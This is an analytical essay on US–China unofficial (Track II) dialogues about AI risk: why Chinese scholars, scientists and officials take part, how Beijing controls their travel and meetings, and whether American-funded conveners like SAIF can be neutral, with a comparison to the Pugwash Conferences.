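A Chinese scholar who wants American officials to hear an idea, or wants to know what they may do next, has good reason to prefer a convener with contacts in Washington. A convener without those contacts would be of little use for either purpose, however independent it was.

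In the clearest example, Sarah Beran used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming military contacts. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channel at their 2023 summit in California, according to NPR. For Beran's approach to work, the Chinese participants had to believe the suggestions came from influential people and be able to report them to their own government. The meetings were valuable because neither group was fully separate from its state.

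Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, makes a stronger claim for Track II. He says the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at this level. The newsletter on the May 2026 summit credits the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Both could have contributed. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years when the officials met, which was ample time for experts to develop the idea. Hass's description of the Geneva meeting as a shambles also makes it unlikely that the officials reached the agreement without outside help. But Shanahan's "only" is hard to justify, because he and Hass both take part in Track II and neither traces the agreement to a particular unofficial meeting.

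Scott Kennedy, who runs economic dialogues at CSIS, told NPR that the talks help policymakers understand each other's red lines and likely reactions, but cannot replace leadership and need some support from both governments. Edelman likewise said in Geneva that participants in a Track II meeting can never claim better access than those in official talks and can only hope to have better ideas.

American conveners are open about their government connections. Hass worked on Xi's previous state visit to the United States, and Carnegie reported in 2022 that it shared the findings of its US–China dialogues with officials in both countries. Carnegie's president, Avril Haines, was Biden's director of national intelligence, and William Burns left the Carnegie presidency in 2021 to run the CIA. These careers would alarm a security official in Beijing who suspects that American nonprofits are a cover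 for spies. They could also attract a scholar who wants to reach Washington, and one person could easily have both reactions.

This account of Chinese motives is an inference from what the talks have achieved. No Chinese participant is known to have said publicly that a host's connections matter more than its independence. The account also fits SAIF less well than some other conveners. SAIF is a young organisation with few former officials, and its main attraction is probably the chance to work with Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and other famous scientists.

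### Scientists, scholars, officials and companies

Chinese scientists have been the most willing to make alarming claims publicly. At a government-backed AI conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that humanity had found a way to create a species far more powerful than itself. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", according to Singer and colleagues. Zeng Yi has warned the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They make these arguments to Chinese and international audiences as well as at SAIF's meetings, so the claims evidently did not come from SAIF.

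Foreign-policy scholars are more cautious, and usually write about what governments should do. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS wants China and the US to name the departments responsible for AI risks, decide which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo would add a crisis channel with clear rules on when to use it. Zhou welcomes any conversation between the two countries, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, called for the official dialogue to resume during a visit to Davos in January 2026.

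None of these three proposals requires an American nonprofit, and some would have officials take over work that has been done in unofficial meetings. Sun and Zhou belong to the centre that works with Brookings, so the proposals don't imply that the scholars dislike conveners. They seem to see unofficial talks as preparation for official ones. If so, a convener could become less important to them as the new intergovernmental dialogue develops, even if its reputation stays the same.

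Officials have been selective about format. They met the IDAIS scientists only after the scientists had finished their statements, so they could praise or ignore the text without having negotiated it. They took part openly in the Asia Society's meeting, which a department of their own Party hosted. They have also given practical help. In *Scholarly Recoupling*, Kennedy (2024) thanks China's foreign ministry and the US State Department for quickly handling visa applications for meetings of Chinese and American scholars in 2023. A ministry that regarded CSIS as hostile could have delayed them without giving a reason.

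Companies are the hardest group to assess. Three people from Chinese AI companies signed the Beijing statement: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Tian Tian, the chief executive of the AI security company RealAI. None of them signed in Venice, where the only signatory from a Chinese company was Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor. The three executives may have lost interest, or they may have been too busy to fly to Italy. Nobody from DeepSeek signed any of the first three statements.

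Chinese companies have more immediate worries than who funds a dialogue. When Samm Sacks visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were anxious about a new regulation on companion chatbots, and some had removed their AI agents from app stores (Sacks, Financial Times, November 2026). An executive with such concerns might attend an international meeting to learn how foreign companies test their products, or stay away to avoid regulators' attention. Sacks does not report what the companies thought of conveners.

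### What American participants say has changed

Shanahan believes his Chinese counterparts have become more willing to discuss the dangers of AI. He told NPR that he was hearing this "for the first time", from a country that he thinks sees itself as the underdog. Sacks's summer meetings reinforced her view that the two countries have a lot in common, despite their quarrels over chips and intellectual property, but she does not describe a change in willingness to discuss AI's dangers.

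In Geneva, Edelman similarly heard the Chinese side complain that technology moves faster than government. Americans have said the same for years, but he thought it significant to hear it from China. He also said that Chinese participants had raised the danger that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons.

All three witnesses are Americans who believe in these talks, but Chinese writing supports part of their account. In a May 2026 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Sacks also cites a September report, linked to China's internet regulator, that discusses a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI and calls for developers' systems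 to be tested before release.

Chinese interest in AI risk has probably grown, as Shanahan says. According to Sacks, a September article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a weapon in a "cognitive war" that threatens China's political system. NPR reports that the Chinese government focuses on regime stability and self-reliance in hardware, while the US government focuses on hacking and loss of control. Experts told NPR that this difference also affects the unofficial talks.

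Neither Shanahan nor Sacks says that Chinese participants have changed their minds about the conveners. Growing fear of AI can lead someone to accept an invitation from a host they trust no more than before.

### Trust, usefulness or instruction

Chinese participants might attend because they trust the convener, because they expect to gain something, or because someone in authority told them to go.

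Trust is possible, particularly between individuals. Xiao and Edelman have worked together for years, and scientists such as Yao and Bengio shared a professional world before any of these dialogues began. But the meetings require less trust in the host because participants can check the agenda and the text themselves. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS usually meet in third countries and compare definitions that their governments have already published. Yao helped to convene IDAIS, and everyone can read a statement before signing it. The end of Tsinghua's joint centre with Brookings suggests that the university's confidence in its partner had limits, although it may have had other reasons.

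The conveners' usefulness explains more of how Chinese scholars and institutions treat them. Singer and colleagues describe how several of the scientists and scholars who signed the IDAIS statements later built the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international discussions of AI risk. It was launched in Paris in February 2025, at an event hosted by Yao's Qi Zhi Institute and Xue Lan's research institute at Tsinghua. They argue that taking part in international meetings and statements had helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. On this account, the scientists gained authority at home from working with foreigners, including SAIF, and Beijing gained a voice in discussions outside the United Nations. The paper draws on dozens of interviews, but Singer convenes dialogues for Carnegie, and the argument reflects well on people who do that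 work.

Instruction is harder to rule out because such an order would not be public. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues note that research priorities tend to follow national goals. Chan told the Brookings panel that official dialogue matters because it brings a "green light from the top". Government staff probably attended the Asia Society's August 2026 meeting under ordinary instructions, since their own Party was hosting it.

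The scientists seem less likely to be acting mainly on instruction. Chinese researchers were worrying about catastrophic AI risks by the late 2010s, several years before SAIF existed or the Party leadership had adopted AI safety as a goal. Yao's prediction that humans could be eliminated also went much further than anything the leadership was saying in 2024. Someone in authority may have permitted him to work with SAIF, but his interest evidently didn't come from an order.

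The best explanation for Tsinghua CISS's participation in the Brookings dialogue is that it has permission to attend and finds the dialogue useful. This accounts for seven years of meetings with a partner that also hosts the leaders of a congressional committee on competition with China, even if Chinese scholars don't consider Brookings independent or neutral. The official AI dialogue may provide a test. If officials begin to meet regularly and Tsinghua CISS still wants two meetings a year with Brookings, it must value something besides access to Washington.

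## How does Beijing decide who may take part?

No single Chinese office is known to approve the participants in unofficial AI talks. Who screens them depends on where the meeting takes place and who employs them. In mainland China, the police can stop an event, but the law governing foreign nonprofits does not require organisers to submit a guest list. For a meeting abroad, each Chinese participant needs permission to travel. A professor probably gets it from their university, while a leading researcher at an AI company reportedly needs it from the central authorities in Beijing.

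| Decision | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a foreign nonprofit may open an office | A supervising agency, then the police | Law |
| Whether a one-off event may go ahead | A Chinese partner files it, and the police can stop it | Law |
| Whether the partner may host it | Probably the partner's superiors | Presumed |
| Whether a state employee may take a private trip abroad | The employer | Internal documents |
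| Whether a state employee may attend a dialogue abroad | Probably the employer, sometimes with a higher body | Presumed |
| Whether a leading AI company researcher may go abroad | Central authorities, agency unnamed | Press reports |
| Whether to ban someone from leaving for reasons of technology security | The commerce ministry or another central department | Regulation |
| Who joins a Chinese delegation | Probably the Chinese co-host and the members' employers | Presumed |

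### Holding a meeting in mainland China

The overseas NGO law has governed foreign nonprofits in mainland China since January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was its main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*. The police also enforce it. In the English text on the Beijing police's website, the law applies to foundations, "think tanks" and other nonprofits established overseas, so it covers Brookings and Carnegie as well as SAIF.

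A nonprofit can work in China permanently or temporarily. To work there permanently, it must register an office and have been active abroad for more than two years. It must first get an agency, usually a ministry or a body with strong government backing, to agree to supervise it. It then has 30 days to apply to the police, who want evidence of where its money comes from and have 60 days to decide. Once registered, it must get the agency's approval each year for its planned projects and spending.

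Many nonprofits struggle to find a supervising agency. Agencies worry that they could be liable for what a foreign nonprofit does, and the law is vague about their duties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026). Even so, 62 foreign nonprofits opened offices in 2025, the most in five years, and China had 728 such offices by March 2026.

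Shanghai has made registration easier for some of these nonprofits. Since January 2026 the authorities in its Lin-gang district have been able to supervise technology organisations themselves. They also reimburse half the cost of some events, up to 2 million yuan for a global one. An AI safety nonprofit might count as a technology organisation, but a group that convenes talks on nuclear command would find that harder to argue.

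Temporary activities suit a convener that holds one meeting at a time. The convener needs a Chinese partner unit, which must be a state organ, a public institution such as a state university, a "people's organization" or a registered social organisation. Companies are not eligible. At least 15 days before the event, the partner files these documents with the police:

- proof that the foreign nonprofit legally exists
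- the written agreement between the nonprofit and the partner
- the event's name, purpose, place and duration
- evidence of its costs and sources of funding, with the partner's bank details
- any approvals that the partner needed from other authorities

Other regulations may require more, and the police could presumably ask for names. Formally, the partner only notifies the police. But they must tell the partner to stop the event immediately if they think it threatens national security or is political. The law does not define "political activities". Its list of suitable fields includes science and education but not security or diplomacy. A meeting on how to keep advanced AI under human control could pass as science, while one on AI in nuclear command would give the police an easy reason to object.

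The law also restricts funding. The convener must pay for the event through the partner's bank account and may not raise donations in China. Chinese organisations and individuals may not take money to carry out activities for a foreign nonprofit that has neither registered nor filed. These rules affect whether Chinese officials know who funds the conveners. If SAIF's partners filed its Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the police received evidence of the meeting's funding. They may have accepted SAIF itself as the source, but they could have asked about its donors.

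The meeting's two named partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are the most likely to have filed. It is unclear whether either was legally a partner unit. SAIF probably could not have registered an office by then, because it separated from FAR.AI only in the second half of 2024.

It is also unclear whether a short private meeting needs a filing. The police ministry had not formally defined a "temporary activity" when the online magazine ChinaFile published *What is the Foreign NGO Law*. In 2017 ASAE, an American association for people who run associations, gave its members a rough guide, *China's Overseas NGO Law*. It advised that co-sponsoring a 300-person conference in Beijing would probably require a filing, but sending one speaker to a private workshop would not, so long as the subject was not politically sensitive. A closed meeting of 25 scientists on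 AI catastrophe is small but sensitive, so a cautious Chinese host would probably file. A filing lasts at most a year, although ChinaFile found that a fair number of nonprofits had kept programmes going longer by filing again.

The partner must separately obtain any approvals the state requires for the event. Under China's rules for international conferences, larger or more sensitive meetings generally need approval from higher authorities. A university would probably apply first to its own foreign affairs office and then, if necessary, to the ministry that oversees the university. Nobody has published the approvals for any of the AI dialogues, so the bodies that gave them are unknown.

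Beijing can also influence who comes from America. State Council Order No. 841, a regulation on leaving and entering China, took effect on 15 September 2026. It makes anyone who writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, and organisations that issue false ones face fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, according to Xinhua's text of the order. A Chinese institute that invited American experts to talks on military AI but described them as a general academic exchange would risk a fine. The order also requires border and visa officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners whom Beijing has sanctioned.

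### Travel by scholars and officials

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS usually meet in third countries, where the NGO law does not apply, but Chinese participants may still need permission to travel. Nye and Sun (2026), in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy*, describe internal travel rules from a national ministry, a provincial department and a university. Registered staff must hand their passports and their permits for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan to the personnel department. They must apply separately for each private trip and ask again to change the itinerary. Serving officials of deputy bureau rank or above generally cannot go without a special reason. By 2023 some employers also asked ordinary employees to sign a confidentiality pledge or find a colleague to act as guarantor.

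These rules date from 2015 to 2017 and cover private trips. A scholar who attends a dialogue for a state university is usually travelling for work, so the employer has to decide whether the meeting is worthwhile as well as whether the scholar may leave. Work trips probably receive at least as much scrutiny as holidays, but there is no public example from an AI dialogue. A higher body may also have to approve the trip if the scholar is senior or the subject is sensitive.

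Even less is known about whether participants must clear their papers and remarks. No participant has described submitting a text for approval, and no public rule is known to require it for a Track II meeting. The employer would normally see the invitation and so know the subject. Experienced scholars may not need anyone to check their words, since they already know what would cause trouble at home.

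These controls have not kept foreign-policy scholars in China, since those at Tsinghua CISS still travel to meet Brookings.

### Travel by people who build AI

Scientists and executives at AI companies face tighter restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to its unnamed sources, officials feared that these people might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. This was advice, not a ban, but those who went were supposed to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterward whom they had met.

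Reports from 2026 describe something closer to a permit system. In May, Bloomberg reported travel restrictions on top AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes them to fears that Western companies were poaching Chinese talent. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that by the end of September founders, leading researchers and managers needed permission from the central authorities even for short private trips, and that the authorities had also put their spouses and children on the lists of people covered.

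The 2025 advice reportedly concerned travel to the United States and its allies, but the 2026 restrictions apply to foreign travel in general. A convener who wants someone from DeepSeek to attend can therefore no longer avoid the problem by moving the meeting from Washington to Singapore.

No published regulation sets out such a permit system, and the reports do not identify the office that runs it. Order No. 841 is much narrower. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the order as allowing central government departments, including the commerce ministry, to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The order limits its other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. The authorities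 must normally explain the ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security, so a scientist might discover the ban only at the airport.

Officials told Xinhua that one reason for the order was that some people had left China and then illegally transferred technology abroad. The order took effect while China and the United States were accusing each other of stealing AI models' capabilities, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It alarmed many ordinary people, but *841 号令深度解读* (Song and Guan, 2026), a law firm's guide to the order, concludes that it creates no general requirement for permission to leave. Most scholars therefore face the same rules from their employers as before. The reported permit system for AI companies goes well beyond the order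 because it applies to people who have broken no rule.

The authorities have also used exit bans without naming a specific controlled technology. In March 2026 they summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the founders of the AI agent company Manus, to Beijing. They barred the two from leaving the country while the state planning agency reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, which it blocked in April. Nye and Sun point out that the agency cited no entry on China's list of restricted technologies. An engineer therefore cannot rely on that list to judge what is safe to discuss abroad.

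Technical talks face a serious difficulty because some safety research also makes AI more capable. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to control but also more useful to its owner, including for military purposes. The paper mostly addresses Western worries about leaks to China here, but a Chinese security official could equally object to leaks to the West. It recommends subjects that involve few technical secrets, such as red lines for AI development, companies' safety practices and possible paths to a catastrophe. The IDAIS statements mostly keep to such subjects.

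A convener who wants people from Chinese companies to attend now has a strong reason to meet in mainland China, despite the NGO law. Three company executives signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing but did not sign in Venice. The reported restrictions came too late to explain this, but they would make a trip like the one to Venice harder today.

Washington also affects who can attend, because a Chinese expert may miss a meeting in America for lack of a visa. In an October 2025 agreement, American and Chinese experts asked the United States to consider easing visa approvals for Chinese scholars of chips and AI who want to attend conferences.

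### One Chinese delegation

The same agreement contains an unusually full list of Chinese participants. The agreement came from a Track II dialogue on the digital economy that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025 with its Chinese co-convener, the China-U.S. Green Fund. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) names 16 Chinese delegates and eight Americans. The table counts the Chinese delegates by the first institution in each person's entry.

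| Type of institution | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, Cai Yimao of Peking University |
| Industry and finance associations | 4 | Wang Junjie of the China Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Academies and research institutes | 3 | Gong Ke of an AI strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| Companies | 2 | Li Wei of the silicon company NSIG |

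Nine of the 16 came from state universities or the national academies of sciences and engineering. No one represented a ministry, as one would expect at a Track II meeting. No one came from a leading AI developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, either. Travel restrictions cannot explain the developers' absence, since the meeting was in Beijing. The agenda also covered chips and wireless networks, which explains some of the choices of participants.

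The delegates evidently wanted developers in future talks. Together with the Americans, they recommended that "leading labs and AI safety experts" hold a dialogue on loss of control over AI. They also proposed bringing AI companies into official talks so that governments would not lose touch with the industry.

Some of these people have also taken part in other dialogues. Xiao also works with Brookings, and a year later Gong was on the Hong Kong panel that discussed the American call for a slowdown. The authorities may be comfortable with a small group of experienced people. But American conveners may also keep asking for them because they know the subject and have been good to work with.

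The list is not enough to settle this, because it leaves out anyone who declined an invitation or failed to get permission. It is also unclear who chose the delegation. Xu Lin, who led it, chairs the co-convening fund and so probably had a large say, but the members' employers may have had a veto.

A person's connections to government also may not be apparent from their job title. Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation, is listed as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina, but he was also President Obama's first director of national intelligence. The agreement describes the participants as former officials and experts from both countries, yet none of the Chinese entries mentions a past government post. Classifying the Chinese delegates by their current titles could therefore miss similar connections.

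### What participants can say, and whom they tell

Before he ran SAIF, Fynn Heide co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers. The guide expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government on average than Americans, and warned that this might limit what the Chinese participants could say. It opposed excluding them for this reason, citing the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons even though the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did.

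The guide suggests that organisers keep confidential who said what, and consider withholding some participants' names. A convener can promise that participants will respect this, but in mainland China it cannot guarantee confidentiality from the state. Within 30 days of a temporary activity, the foreign nonprofit and its Chinese partner must send the police a written report on what they did and how they spent the money. The law does not require a record of individual remarks, but if the police suspect a violation, they can question those involved, copy documents and examine bank accounts.

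Foreign participants often assume that their Chinese counterparts report back. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior American official who takes part in talks on military AI said that every meeting probably includes someone whose job is to collect information on the Americans. The former official did not mind, saying, "We actually want to impart information." The Americans also report back to some extent. Before the Thailand meeting, in May 2024, they met Pentagon officials to discuss their plans, and they expected to return afterwards to discuss the results.

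An audience at home can make participants more guarded, but they do not just recite official statements at these meetings. The former official recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected, he asked whether the result would be "One dead American?" He may have been joking, but a superior is unlikely to have approved the remark in advance.

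In the agreement on the digital economy, the Chinese delegates acknowledged that their country's retaliatory controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, could reduce its market share. They also described the controls as a response to American restrictions on chips, which is their government's position. The delegates could apparently discuss a policy's drawbacks as long as they did not challenge the government's reason for it.

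Organisers can make that kind of discussion easier. In the talks on military AI, the Chinese participants at first preferred broad principles. The Americans responded with scenarios, including one in which an algorithm's mistake kills a pilot from another country. They called the countries "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". The invented names presumably let the Chinese participants examine how such an accident could happen without commenting on their own armed forces. The former official thought the exercise persuaded them that principles alone would not be enough.

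New security rules may make other subjects harder to discuss. Nye and Sun report that an April 2026 order on supply chains allows the authorities to act against anyone who breaks state rules while collecting supply-chain information in China. Participants at the October 2025 Beijing meeting discussed chips and rare earths in detail. Chinese hosts might now hesitate to include those topics again, although no dialogue is known to have dropped them because of the order.

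### How quickly a dialogue can stop

The police can end a meeting in mainland China by telling the Chinese partner to stop, and the law does not require them to give advance notice. If Beijing sanctioned the convener, as it did the Hudson Institute, Chinese institutions would have to stop working with it anywhere.

Beijing can disrupt a meeting abroad just as easily, and much less visibly. Employers can withhold a few passports or refuse to approve a trip, and the convener may hear only that a guest has become too busy, so informal suspensions are almost impossible to count. No AI Track II dialogue is publicly known to have ended on Beijing's orders, but some could have lapsed this way without explanation.

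Beijing also has a reason to keep unofficial talks going in a crisis, because they can help restart official contacts, as they did after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### Permission as a sign of interest

Vetting can help conveners, because a participant whose employer approved the trip and wants a report afterwards can take an idea from the meeting to someone in government. An independent scholar without that connection might speak more freely but have no one in government to pass the idea to.

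One American participant in the military AI talks believes they helped put AI on the agenda for Biden and Xi's summit in November 2023, where it was one of seven subjects on which the leaders wanted results. The participant told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been included without Track II, because officials on both sides had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. The participant naturally wants to believe that the talks mattered, but the explanation is plausible. It would also mean that someone on the Chinese side reported the discussions to officials.

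Reports from these talks may not reach the right office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand advanced models best often lack the power to decide policy. In China, those with a stake in AI talks include the internet regulator, the planning agency, the armed forces, and the ministries responsible for industry, science, foreign affairs, policing and state security. None has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. A professor's report on a meeting about weapons could interest the foreign ministry but never reach the armed forces.

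Who gives permission also matters. A university that lets a professor attend a routine meeting in Munich may only want to maintain its foreign contacts, so its consent is weak evidence that China's leaders are interested. If the central authorities really do rule on every trip by a leading DeepSeek researcher, that researcher's attendance at a dialogue in Geneva would be much stronger evidence.

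## Can an American-funded convener be neutral between Washington and Beijing?

An American-funded convener probably cannot be neutral between Washington and Beijing, but it can treat both sides fairly and let them check that it does. A promise of neutrality is easy to attack, because a critic only has to find one opinion the convener holds or one donor who has taken sides. During the Cold War, a wealthy American industrialist paid for scientists from both blocs to meet. Some critics thought the meetings were too friendly to communism, and others thought they were too hostile.

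### Non-partisan money and impartial hosts

Before he ran a convener, SAIF's director co-wrote a 2023 guide for conveners with Guest and others. The guide says that a dialogue should be non-partisan and that outsiders should be able to see that it is. A country that thinks a meeting is biased against it will probably ignore the meeting's recommendations. People may also refuse to attend because they dislike the bias or fear for their reputations, and their employers may stop them from going.

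The guide therefore advises organisers to use non-partisan funding. It defines a non-partisan foundation as one that is not strongly associated with a political party or with a "particularly hawkish or dovish stance" towards a participating country.

This definition covers parties and countries but not the subject of the talks. A foundation could have no opinion about China but still be convinced that AI might kill everyone. That view is contested, since Gao Wen and other senior Chinese scientists want development to come first. A donor that pays only for talks on extreme risk has already decided which dangers deserve attention, even if it favours neither country.

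The guide also cites Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of Track II talks, who advises facilitators to be impartial but not neutral. He thinks they should treat participants fairly but state any strong views they have. The guide adds that facilitators should disclose their motives from the start, because participants who discover an unexpected motive later will trust them less.

By this standard, SAIF can believe that AI threatens humanity and say so, as long as it gives a Chinese scientist who disagrees the same time to speak and the same chance to change the text. Jones wrote mainly about violent conflicts, and the guide leaves open how far his advice on facilitators applies to AI. The advice seems to apply well, since the people who organise talks on AI catastrophe usually have strong opinions about it.

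### Do SAIF's donors pass the test?

One can reasonably argue that an American-funded convener can be neutral between Washington and Beijing. Open Philanthropy has funded both dialogue with China and research that supported chip controls, so it is not clearly hawkish or dovish. The Packard Foundation gives to many causes unrelated to AI or China.

The first objection is that a Chinese official could easily associate both Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn with American chip controls because of their other grants. Funding both sides of an argument still involves them in it.

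Party politics is a problem too. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced in 2016 that they would give $20 million to help Democrats defeat Donald Trump. This was their own political giving, but a Republican senator might not distinguish it from Open Philanthropy's grants.

The Packard Foundation lists its 2026 grant for IDAIS under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". It listed the previous year's grant under "Special Initiatives", and the change may be only internal bookkeeping. But Chinese officials have long objected to American money for democracy and rights, and the new category could make this grant look like more of it.

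SAIF's funding is therefore better described as mixed than non-partisan. A meeting with mixed funding can still be fair, but SAIF would need to be ready to explain its donors' chip grants if Chinese participants ask about them.

### Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton

Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met during the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences grew out of a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists, that called on scientists to meet and help prevent nuclear war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell read it out in London in July 1955.

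Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, offered within days to pay for the meeting if it was held at his lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Sachse (2020) recounts in *Patronage Impossible* that Russell's circle found this unacceptable, along with a similar offer from the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the meeting in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis of 1956 made travel too uncertain. They then accepted Eaton's offer, and 22 scientists from ten countries met at his lodge in July 1957.

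Eaton paid for the first two conferences in full, and the organisers soon relied on his office almost as much as on his money. His assistant, Betty Royon, ran the secretariat, whose staff processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers during the second conference. In 1959 the scientists met without his help at Baden, near Vienna. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who organised the conferences, later judged that meeting less effective than the earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". They returned to Eaton's lodge that August.

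Meanwhile, Eaton was making himself famous as an American friend of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On national television in May 1958 he compared the FBI unfavourably with the Gestapo. In 1960 the Soviet Union awarded him the Lenin Peace Prize. He also held his own retreats at Pugwash and seldom explained that they were separate from the scientists' conferences. The American organisers feared the public would see them as "Eaton's puppets".

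In September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton saying that "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow. Three American members of the organising committee responded with a public letter saying that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor had any say in their content. From then on he would not fund them and could attend only as a guest.

If the letter was accurate, Eaton's public reputation was enough to damage the conferences in the United States, so a rule against donors choosing topics would not have solved the problem. His friendship with Khrushchev embarrassed the Americans but did not trouble Moscow, and the Soviet members were much less worried about his reputation. Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet chemist on the committee, thought a good press officer could correct any false impressions, and he pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton.

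Pugwash was still accused of bias after it broke with Eaton. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the organisers' claim to be politically neutral did little to satisfy their Western critics. The organisers had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while rejecting Western claims that they were communist "stooges". Guest and colleagues note that other groups avoided Pugwash because they thought it was too anti-communist. Criticism from both sides doesn't prove that an organisation is neutral, since each side may have noticed a different real bias.

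Pugwash nevertheless became useful to governments. Two men who would soon advise President Kennedy, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, attended the Moscow conference in November 1960. Sachse says the contacts made there and at later meetings contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. She thinks this success depended on the discretion the Americans had demanded, including the break with Eaton. But Kennedy was elected the same month as the Moscow conference, and a friendlier administration might have used the conferences anyway. President Johnson's administration later kept its distance because it feared political attacks.

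Open Philanthropy, SAIF's largest known donor, has studied this history. Karnofsky (2019) announced in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* that Open Philanthropy was funding historical work, including a review of the literature on Pugwash. SAIF began four years later, and the 2023 guide cites the review.

The comparison has limits. Eaton was a showman who gave speeches at the conferences he paid for, and his sympathies embarrassed the scientists mainly in his own country. SAIF's donors could cause it trouble in both capitals. Critics in Beijing might object to the donors' chip grants, and critics in Washington might object to their support for talks with China.

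### Equal numbers and unequal freedom

A convener that invites twelve experts from each country can choose the Americans itself, but a Chinese university or a higher authority may decide which of the Chinese experts can attend. If all 24 sign a statement, the Americans' signatures show what they think. The Chinese experts are less free, so their signatures show what they are willing to say and what their superiors will probably tolerate.

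Inviting more Chinese delegates doesn't make an American-funded convener neutral. The National Committee's Beijing meeting in October 2025 had twice as many Chinese delegates as American ones, but the Chinese delegates were no freer to disagree with their government.

The Pugwash organisers had the same difficulty. Soviet committee members attended only if their leaders allowed it, and a KGB translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was always there. Sachse says Pavlichenko's presence always influenced what the Soviet members could say in meetings, although they could still talk privately with a trusted Western colleague on a walk.

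Western participants were under pressure too. The Moscow conference was first postponed from April 1960 because too few suitable Americans agreed to come. Several more withdrew that summer because they feared attacks at home during the presidential campaign. The organisers insisted on balanced delegations, so Rotblat had to postpone the meeting again. Once Britain's Foreign Office saw the conferences as useful, it tried to influence who went and what they said. Western governments can therefore interfere as well, but an American scientist in 1960 could ignore the pressure and still attend.

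A convener also chooses who joins the American delegation. Guest and colleagues recommend people who will engage constructively and who hold a range of views about the other country, so that a delegation is not all hawks or all doves. These aims can conflict, because some hawks think the dialogue is a mistake. If the convener leaves them out, the Chinese participants will meet Americans who are friendlier, on the whole, than those their government has to deal with.

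A convener that needs Beijing's permission also has a reason to avoid certain subjects and guests before anyone complains. After Beijing's sanctions on the Hudson Institute, which had hosted Taiwan's president, a convener might hesitate to invite a Taiwanese expert on chips. Outsiders would find this self-censorship hard to detect. The 2023 guide advises organisers not to dwell on military uses of AI, because the subject encourages people to think that one country's gain is the other's loss. A convener that followed this advice could end up with the same agenda as one that was afraid of Beijing.

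Conveners may censor themselves to please Washington as well. Before the Moscow conference, Wiesner wanted the chemist Linus Pauling to stay away. Pauling was in trouble with a Senate subcommittee for refusing to name fellow campaigners against nuclear tests, and Wiesner feared bad publicity. The committee also declined Topchiev's request to send Pauling a message of support.

### Is mutual interest enough?

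In a conversation with Brookings, R. David Edelman said that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks rest on mutual interest, not trust, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union also managed to discuss their security at times. If he is right, the host may not need to be neutral either. A Chinese expert who fears AI-enabled terrorism can help Brookings define a dangerous incident while believing that Brookings wants America to win the AI race.

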